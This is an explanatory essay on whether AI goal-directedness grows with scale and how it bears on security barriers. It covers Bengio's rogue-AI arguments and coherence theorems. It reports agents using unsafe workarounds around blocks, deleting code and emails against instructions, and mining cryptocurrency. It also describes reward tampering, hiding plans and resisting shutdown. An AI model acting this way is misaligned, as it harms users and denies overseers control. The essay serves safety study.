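# Goal-directed behaviour in AI systems: whether it grows with scale and how it bears on security barriers

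## What does it mean for an AI system to be goal-directed?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its capabilities to bring about a particular outcome. Psychologists and biologists study it in people and animals, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now study it in language models that write and run programs, browse the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. Users value goal-directed systems because they keep working when they meet an obstacle. Safety researchers worry about the same trait because the obstacle may be a deliberate restriction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems to use unethical or unsafe means to a longer-term end. They add that, under many ethical principles, goal-directedness should be only partial.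 For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what text it produces for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict how each text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which encodes a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions, because both are plausible continuations.

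Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. Developers first train it on chosen examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a procedure assigns each one a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests. RL shapes a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. A policy may plan explicitly, like a chess program that searches through possible continuations, or implicitly, like a chess network that proposes a move at once.

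Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding software around it called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a command line or a browser. It passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result as new input, and repeats this until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. The paper calls the range of actions open to an agent its affordances, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who has no affordances, however intelligent they are.

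On one account, a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A model that has only learned the distribution of human text does not qualify, because the data determine what it should predict, so it has no preferred outcome. Instruction tuning and human feedback typically add such preferences. Scaffolding can add them without further training, because a base model with a goal written into its input will produce what a person with that goal would presumably have written next.

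### Three readings of the term

Researchers understand goal-directedness in three main ways, and each calls for different evidence. On the oldest view, calling a system goal-directed is a useful way to describe its behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of nature to its material make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance means assuming that it will do what its makers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett held that if the intentional stance yields many reliable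 predictions of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", as the abstract of his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) puts it.

Dennett's criterion, that a system has goals if attributing them helps predict its behaviour, can seem far too generous, since a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replied that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help predict anything, because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the desire to fit. A thermostat is a borderline case. It could be described as wanting the room warmer, but the same device could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heating a room. If it had more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, fewer alternative descriptions would fit.

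Dennett also denied that this makes goals a matter of taste. Anyone may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. In his example, Martian physicists who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The corresponding evidence for an AI agent is that it reaches the same result by different means. An observer can test for this by putting the agent in unfamiliar situations and checking whether "it is trying to bring about X" predicts its actions better than assuming habit or chance does.

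The check is harder with language models than with animals. An observer who sees a dog approach unattended food can assume the dog is hungry and infer what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same action. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems actually have the forms of agency people attribute to them. That finding weighs against strong claims about machine minds, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a goal can be the best available predictor of what an agent will do next.

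Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness differently, as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They object to definitions that equate goal-directedness with success, because success mostly reflects ability. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest possible tower, but it is fully goal-directed if it does the best its poor measurements allow. They therefore score an agent by comparing its performance on the whole task with how it would perform if it fully used the abilities it shows on the parts. They also test whether an agent gives up or starts again after a setback, such as the collapse of a half-built tower. Persistence alone can be misleading, however, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which can look like determination.

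On the remaining reading, a goal is an internal representation that drives action. An investigator must find that representation and then show that changing it changes the behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, attempted both with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, which had to steer through small text-based mazes to a goal square. They trained classifiers, known as probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze that identified about 70% of its cells. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded one, so many failures came from a false picture of the maze and not from a missing goal. The evidence that the representation drives behaviour is weaker. Altering the internal activity changed the model's choice of moves only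 when it was done across all layers of the network at once, and the paper leaves the causal link as an open problem. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these approaches measures an objective property. If a mouse in a maze heads for a piece of cheese, its goal may be this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path is consistent with all three. Looking inside the mouse may not settle which, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and because part of what makes something a goal lies outside the animal. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while registering only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks,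 each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

The granularity problem seems real, and nobody has solved it in general. The experiment is less decisive, since a failure to read goals from the weights of simple networks does not show that activity inside a language model is equally opaque. Arghal and colleagues did recover the approximate position of the goal square. Dennett had already accepted that two rival descriptions of a system might predict it about equally well, and held that this too would be a fact about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value when researchers state their assumptions. For the study of barriers, the capability reading is probably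 the most useful of the three, because it can be applied without settling what goes on inside the model and it distinguishes the capabilities an agent has from those it uses.

### A refused download

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program's tests pass. The program needs a software library, but the company's network blocks the agent's attempt to download it. One version of the agent stops and reports that the tests can't run because the network blocked the download of a library they need. Another version retries the download, changes an unrelated setting, and retries again. A third looks for another way to get the library. It may find an approved copy on the company's own servers, or it may look for a way around the network restriction.

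The agent that looks for another route shows the clearest sign of goal-directedness, because it changes its means while keeping the same end. If the user cancelled the tests, we would expect it to stop searching. The agent that keeps retrying is persistent, but its actions have little to do with what would achieve the result. In the *Permission Denied* (2026) experiments, a coding agent met an average of 10.5 refusals in runs where it hit a network block, compared with 1.4 in runs where it hit a missing system privilege. These counts alone do not show whether the agent was repeating the same attempt or trying something new.

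The agent that reports the failure is the hardest to classify. It may be unable to find another route, or it may be able to find one but not inclined to. It may also be fully goal-directed, but towards the slightly different goal of passing tests within the company's rules.

A system that is unable to do something lacks the capability, while one that is disinclined to do it lacks the propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Here, a capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is how often it does something that nobody has asked for. To separate them, a tester could explicitly ask the reporting agent, in a safe environment, to find another route. If it succeeds, its earlier restraint did not come from inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026)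 reports that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in how well they performed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the law firm BCLP summarises it, also treats capabilities such as offensive hacking and propensities such as misalignment as separate sources of risk.

Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person directing each step, is also distinct from goal-directedness. All three versions of the coding agent are equally autonomous. An agent that retries a dead connection all night is autonomous but barely goal-directed. A system can also be strongly goal-directed with little autonomy, as in the case of a chess program that only suggests moves to a human player. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists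 autonomy and the complexity of goals as separate components of agency.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a party, so a system can be aligned with one party but not another. In the example, an agent that fetches an approved copy of the library serves everyone involved, while one that bypasses the network restriction may do exactly what the user typed but still act against what the company intended. Both agents are highly goal-directed. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish alignment from control, since sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control.

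In tests, coding agents have sometimes stopped when blocked and sometimes tried to get around the block. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the agent stopped and reported the refusal in every run where an enforced gate closed its path. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), some agents turned to unsafe workarounds. The worst model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in 18.0% of blocked runs. Agents turned to these workarounds only after gathering enough evidence that the task was blocked, and most of this behaviour disappeared once they had a legitimate way to hand the task back. This looks more like pursuit of the task than a general tendency to break rules.

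### Where the goals come from

In the example, the user supplied the goal, as is usual with agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observes that agents often receive specific objectives and access to large amounts of information on their users' computers.

Training gives a model other goals, which it brings to every task. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. It also acknowledges that training is difficult and that a model may not always behave as the document describes. A model's goals may therefore differ from those its developers intended.

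A system can also form instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve a further goal. The coding agent needed a library to pass the tests, though nobody had asked it for one. Most instrumental goals are as harmless as this one, but a few, such as gaining wider access, would help with almost any task. Arghal and colleagues built a simple case into their mazes by placing a locked door before the goal square, so that the agent had to fetch a key first. It did so in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, a single action can reflect both a user's goal and an association learned in training, which makes it risky to infer a goal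 from one episode.

### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything meant to stop a system from taking some action, and circumvention means reaching an outcome despite a barrier that was meant to prevent it. Five kinds are at issue:

- instructions, such as a written rule against touching certain files, which work only if the model follows them;
- trained refusals, which post-training instils so that the model itself declines certain requests;
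- permissions, with which the surrounding software allows or denies particular commands, files, accounts or connections;
- isolated environments, which cut the system off from the internet or from computers in real use;
- human approval, where a person must confirm an action before it goes ahead.

Developers combine several of these safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a set of security incidents involving its models. It believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it also holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail.

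Barriers can fail even when the agent does nothing ingenious. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, describes a case in which the agent twice deleted a branch of the user's code even though the software showed fourteen prohibitions as active. In three other episodes, the software blocked actions that the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. An agent whose action is blocked may therefore have trouble telling a deliberate restriction from a malfunction, and an observer who sees a forbidden outcome cannot assume that the agent tried to get round a barrier.

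Two questions remain. Does goal-directedness arise by default as developers train models and make them larger, or only when someone builds it in? And does a more goal-directed system circumvent more of the barriers in its way, or can it pursue a goal at full effort and still stop where it has been told to?

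## What did Yoshua Bengio argue about rogue autonomous AI?

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) that he had known for more than a decade of the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI, but had set it aside because he thought the danger was far off. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT. In May 2023 he set out the case for concern in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims, which makes it fairly easy to see what each conclusion depends on.

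### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them. Those goals may be subgoals of something a person asked for, so the coding agent that looked for a missing library meets this definition in a small way. Bengio calls an entity fully autonomous if its main goal is to survive and reproduce, and he considers this extreme the most dangerous case.

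Hypothesis 1 is that human-level machine intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. Bengio regards this as the scientific consensus. Rejecting it requires believing either that human intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on what brains are made of, not just on the computations they carry out.

Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because computers have other advantages. An AI system can copy itself onto many machines and pool what the copies learn. It can also read much of the internet, which no person could do in a lifetime. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains some learning shortcuts that AI systems still lack. But evolution had to keep the brain's energy use low. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while the computers used to train a leading language model in 2023 drew about a million.

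Three claims follow, and they draw on different premises.

| Claim | Premises it uses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligent AI | Hypotheses 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning, which already produces goal-directed systems, still works at that level |
| 2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity | The two definitions | A conflict with people over resources or power, or people standing in its way, before any harm occurs |
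| 3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2 | Alignment can fail |

Bengio illustrates Claim 2 with an AI that is asked to fix climate change. If the instructions don't make clear enough what counts as harm, the AI may conclude that people are the main obstacle and set out to kill many of them. He then raises the objection that harm isn't inevitable and that researchers may learn to align such systems well enough. He replies that nobody has yet done so, and that a large difference in power could turn a slight misalignment into a serious one. He answers another objection, that people may never build a rogue AI even if they could, by describing how it might happen.

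Hypothesis 1 states only that human-level machine intelligence is possible. In arguing for Hypothesis 2, Bengio treats Hypothesis 1 as though it meant that people understand the principles behind human-level learning, which is a much stronger assumption. Claim 3 avoids this problem because it applies only once people know those principles, but it leaves open when they will. In a follow-up later in 2023, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years.

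### How a rogue AI might come about

In Bengio's account, the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. Few people want to destroy humanity, and those who do generally lack the means. A publicly available recipe for building such an AI could give them the means, especially if they only had to type a goal in ordinary language. Bengio also points to how quickly people got ChatGPT to ignore the restrictions its developers had trained into it. Those users bypassed the restrictions deliberately, so the model needed no goal of its own.

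Bengio argues that a rogue AI could also arise by accident, if a system with an acceptable goal adopts a harmful subgoal to achieve it. He imagines a military system built to destroy an enemy's computer networks. The system infers that it needs more experience and data, treats the enemy's people as obstacles, and acts in ways its designers never intended. He expects armies and companies to run this risk because systems with more autonomy may serve them better.

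Another route is wireheading. The name comes from an experiment in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain. It soon does nothing else, not even eat, and eventually dies. An AI trained with rewards might similarly find a way to supply its own. Keeping the reward coming could then become its dominant goal, and the goals people had given it would hardly matter.

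Bengio and colleagues developed this idea in February 2025 under the name "reward tampering". They distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly specified goal without changing the reward mechanism. They compare a system that tampers with its reward to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but can just take the fish once it is grown.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent's best strategy is to tamper with its reward. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, so an agent that could change it would receive the maximum at every step, whether or not it had done what anyone asked. People who noticed would probably switch the agent off, so an agent trying to maximise its total future reward would also have reason to hide its plans and secure its power supply. They cite a 2022 result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, according to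 which this is the optimal policy under mild assumptions.

That result applies to an agent that maximises long-term reward, and training may not produce one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a simple agent may only learn to associate reward with doing what people ask. They expect a smarter agent to work out where the reward comes from, which would require a detailed understanding of computing and machine learning. In early 2025, they had evidence only of weak forms of tampering in scenarios researchers engineered.

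The last route is competition, which could produce a rogue AI without anyone intending it. Bengio compares AI development to evolution because thousands of engineers and hackers make small changes to programs and prompts, keep the versions that perform best, and share them. He expects this process to favour autonomy, since a system that can act on its own can gather information and learn faster.

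Of the four, competition is the most relevant to whether goal-directedness arises by default. In 2023 Bengio argued that people would add goals and autonomy to AI systems because doing so is profitable, not that a language model acquires goals simply by becoming larger. Competition can also discourage dangerous autonomy, since a customer whose agent deletes files it was told to leave alone has a reason to buy a different one. How strongly competition selects for dangerous autonomy depends on how often buyers notice the damage and whether they are the ones who suffer it.

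### Corporations and loopholes

Bengio comes closest to a claim about barriers when he compares AI to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services without doing harm. That is hard to write as a rule, so society gives them a measurable substitute, which is to maximise profit within the law. Some companies follow this instruction but profit from harm that no law yet forbids, as polluters did before environmental laws. Others break the law because the fine is smaller than the profit. Companies may also lobby for laws that suit them. Bengio compares this to wireheading because the company is then shaping its own objective.

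Bengio writes that the more powerful a corporation is, "the more likely it is to discover loopholes". He asks the reader to imagine a corporation that is smarter than any existing one and can run without people. He argues that such an AI could clearly cause a catastrophe if it discovered serious weaknesses in computer security.

The company analogy suggests that more capable systems will circumvent more barriers, but it does not show that more goal-directed systems will, because the companies all pursue profit and differ only in power. Isolating the effect of goal-directedness would require comparing two equally powerful companies, one of which pursued profit much harder. Bengio does not make this comparison or give figures on how often companies of different sizes exploit loopholes. The analogy is probably best read as an explanation of how AI systems could circumvent barriers without malice.

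The argument also applies to some barriers better than others. Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof description of unacceptable behaviour might have to list exponentially many cases, so any rule of practical length will leave gaps. This is a problem for written instructions, but a blocked network connection doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a sentence. If an agent gets past the block, the cause is more likely to be a technical flaw or an overly broad permission.

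### What the argument leaves out

All of Bengio's claims are about what could happen. Claim 3 is that people could build a potentially rogue AI, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe. A superintelligent agent that never harmed anybody would still count as potentially rogue if its goals had not guaranteed its good behaviour. This makes the claims difficult to refute, but they give no probability of disaster. Bengio argues for action as a precaution. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

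He also acknowledged there that nobody, including him, has a guarantee that current approaches to alignment will fail. Claim 3 requires only that they could fail, which is hard to deny, but a forecast that a rogue AI will appear would require evidence that failure is likely.

Critics have also objected that Bengio's May 2023 essay leaves out a premise. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts, states this premise in its reconstruction of the general argument for AI risk: badly motivated superhuman systems, on the scale likely to occur, would be capable of taking control of the future from humans. A rogue AI might not be capable of this, because by the time anyone can build one, other people will presumably have AI systems of similar ability, some of which they could use for defence.

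Bengio's follow-up does. He asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, each assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something with catastrophic consequences.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
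- D: given A, and B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming for simplicity that they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that P(A) is 0.8, P(B) is 0.1 and P(C) is 0.5. The risk of catastrophe is then 4.4% if defences have a 90% chance of holding, and 22% if they have a 50% chance. The step missing from the original essay can therefore change the answer as much as any other step.

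P(D) is especially hard to estimate because it has to cover every rogue system that anyone builds. If defences had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 such systems, independently, they would have only about a 37% chance of stopping all of them. On the other hand, statement D is only about existing defences, so it leaves out any protection that future AI systems might provide.

Bengio agrees that good AI systems could help to counter rogue ones, but he thinks this would probably require solving alignment first. He worries most about a sudden algorithmic advance that puts one system far ahead of all the others, including those meant to defend against it. Bengio and colleagues add that attack may be easier than defence. If a rogue superintelligence released an engineered virus, friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months or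 years. This example doesn't establish that attackers have the advantage in general, and Bengio and colleagues claim only that the imbalance could be significant.

Other objections concern how soon the danger might arise and whether it exists at all. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has said he does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. After a year of public debates, many of them with LeCun, Bengio (2024) answered a longer list of objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, including the claims that superintelligence would be benevolent by nature and that existing laws are enough.

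### Agency in three parts

By February 2025 Bengio had a more precise account of what makes an AI system dangerous. Drawing on frameworks by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), each of which is a matter of degree.

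They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A system that can answer any question but has no preferences about the world would have no reason to resist its operators, while one with strong preferences but little knowledge would not know how to resist them. Bengio bases his proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" on this reasoning.

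Uuk and colleagues also treat agency as crucial to every loss-of-control scenario they examine, but they divide it differently, into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality fits under intelligence, and efficacy seems to combine intelligence with affordances. Autonomy does not directly match any of the three properties.

Of the three properties, permissions and isolated environments mainly restrict affordances, so they should make even an intelligent system with bad goals safer. But the properties are not independent. Bengio and colleagues observe that a system confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who talk to it, and that skill at hacking or persuasion opens up further actions. An intelligent, goal-directed system may therefore regain some of the affordances that a barrier took away. Goal-directedness can also return if scaffolding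 gives a base model a goal, so removing one property protects people only until someone, or the system itself, restores it.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the risks from agents grow with capabilities and computing power. They reason that escaping human control would take skills such as deception and hacking, so a more capable system is more likely to succeed and could do more damage afterwards. They add that dangerous plans tend to be complicated, so a system with more computing power is better able to find them.

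They add an argument from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose that developers want outcome A but can only train for B, an approximation. At first, improving B also improves A, but beyond some point, improving B further makes A worse. In an apocryphal story, a nail factory with a quota for the number of nails makes many tiny, useless ones, and when the quota changes to weight, it makes enormous, equally useless ones. On this view, a more capable system is more likely to reach the point where pursuing its target works against its developers' intentions.

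These arguments are mainly about capability, and imply that a system with a given misaligned goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Only measurement can settle whether larger models are also more goal-directed or more often misaligned. Bengio and colleagues do cite experimental evidence that current systems become more prone to misalignment and deception with more training compute. The Goodhart argument is also limited, because developers who get better at training may also get better at specifying what they want. Risk would then rise only if capability grew faster than developers' ability to specify their aims.

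### What has changed since 2023

The most obviously dated remark in Bengio's essay is that language models had "little or no agency". His example of how this might change was Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into a goal-driven agent. Developers now train models directly to use software tools and complete tasks. In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that he had expected agentic capabilities to progress, and that they had done so "in an exponential way". His suggested ban on autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4 is also dated, since today's agents run on far more capable models.

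The essay's focus on superintelligence now looks too narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI systems far below that level, and that this has long been possible. The argument depends on a broad definition of control, under which a person can lose a little of it without any catastrophe. Bengio had already moved towards this view in his 2023 follow-up, where he wrote that an AI need not surpass people at every task to be a threat.

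Writers have also begun to use the word "rogue" more loosely. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, applies it to an agent that bulk-deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta while ignoring her commands to stop, and to another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Both acted against what people wanted, but neither caused anything close to the harm to a large fraction of humanity that Bengio's definition requires. Such incidents are evidence that agents can disregard instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could defeat a society's defences.

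In 2023 Bengio wrote that AI systems capable of escaping human control did not yet exist. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called a series of security incidents involving AI agents "a real-world preview" of losing control. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the dangers were "real and imminent", and listed loss of control alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

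He nevertheless told Goldman in January that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" because of his research on Scientist AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than loss of control, since he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. This is compatible with his alarm in September, because he believes that a safer training method exists but that the leading companies are not using it.

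Bengio has also changed his explanation of where an AI's goals come from. In 2023 he mostly described agency as something people would add to language models. By September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he attributed goals to ordinary training, including the stage in which a model learns to imitate human text. When he writes that such systems "seek" or "try", he means that they behave as if they were pursuing what training rewarded, and he makes no claim about consciousness. This usage is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

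He describes a trained agent as searching, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and he argues that a larger model, trained for longer, "searches better". He recommends asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in order to anticipate what more capable agents will do. That is good advice only if training and scale bring systems closer to rational goal-seekers, which some theorists have tried to prove and others dispute.

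## Must a highly capable system behave as if it had goals?

Bengio's advice to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do applies to every highly capable AI system only if capability brings goals with it. There are two arguments that it does, regardless of how developers train the system. The first, the coherence argument, is that a system without consistent goals would keep wasting things it values, so a sufficiently capable system will act as if it were maximising a single measure of success. The second, the long-horizon argument, is that a system can't finish a long, unpredictable task unless it keeps steering back towards a target, and that such steering is a kind of wanting.

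### The money pump

The coherence argument starts from the problems that circular preferences cause. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) describes a customer who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this customer has a mushroom slice and 100 pence, and will pay a penny to swap their slice for one they like better.

| Swap | Slice afterwards | Money left |
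|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 100p |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 99p |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 98p |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 97p |

The customer welcomed every swap but ended up with the same slice and three pence less. After 33 rounds they would have a penny left. No set of scores for the three pizzas can describe these choices. Pineapple would have to score higher than mushroom, onion higher than pineapple, and mushroom higher than onion, so mushroom would have to score higher than itself.

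Someone with circular preferences can lose money without being swindled. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could keep driving between the three cities until the money ran out.

### What the theorems prove

Economists describe consistent preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

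EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome).

An action with an equal chance of an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser would choose a guaranteed outcome worth 6 instead.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states them for lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain:

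- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

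This is a theorem about representing preferences. It does not involve money pumps or intelligence, and it puts no limit on what the utility function rewards. The conclusion that capable AI systems will act as utility maximisers depends on the further assumptions that an agent that breaks an axiom exposes itself to losses by its own standards, and that a capable system will not leave itself exposed. The conclusion that such systems are dangerous also depends on the assumption that maximising a utility function means pursuing goals in the world.

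Omohundro argues that a highly capable system would behave as if it had goals. Markets and natural selection, he says, remove only the irrationalities that competitors are currently exploiting, but an AI able to rewrite itself would try to find and fix every weakness, unless the fix took too many resources. He concludes that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers were very careful, would resist being switched off and try to take resources from other machines. If its designers put a barrier around its code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal, so his argument covers how goal-seeking systems would develop and leaves open whether a capable system must seek goals.

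### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that maximising some utility function is no constraint at all. Take any policy whatever. Let h be the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

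The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and one that follows a list of random actions, though none of these pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. It also works for the pizza customer, who might value holding pineapple, then onion, then mushroom enough to pay three pence for it. An observer who knows only that an AI system is coherent therefore can't rule out any behaviour.

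A twitching robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator does not want to twitch. The utility function U describes the robot perfectly well, but only by restating what it does. A robot that tried to maximise its lifetime total of twitches might well guard its battery and resist repair, and this one would do neither.

Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent system that ignored everything it knew and just twitched. But he argues that this is a fact about the people who build AI, so an argument that relies on it no longer rests on coherence alone.

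Ronny Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks Shah misses a connection between utility functions and goals. In Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a system counts as goal-directed when a utility function describes it more briefly than a direct account of its behaviour would. For a chess program, "it prefers winning" replaces an enormous table of positions and moves. For the twitching robot, the utility function is as long as the list of twitches, so the robot doesn't count as goal-directed. This criterion is close to Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal helps to predict anything. It is a sensible way to tell which systems have goals, but it doesn't show that capable systems must have them.

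Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not only on its behaviour. If the pizza customer cares only about pizza and money, the three pence are a real loss, however an observer describes them. Such an agent has a reason to make its preferences coherent. Shah accepts this for agents that already care about fairly simple things, but thinks the argument assumes goal-directedness from the start.

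Yudkowsky has defended the original argument by pointing to reinforcement learning. An environment that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, so an unusual preference for circular histories would not survive training. This defence seems right for systems trained in this way, but accepting it also means accepting much of Shah's point, because the conclusion now depends on the scoring rather than on the theorem.

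### Options an agent cannot compare

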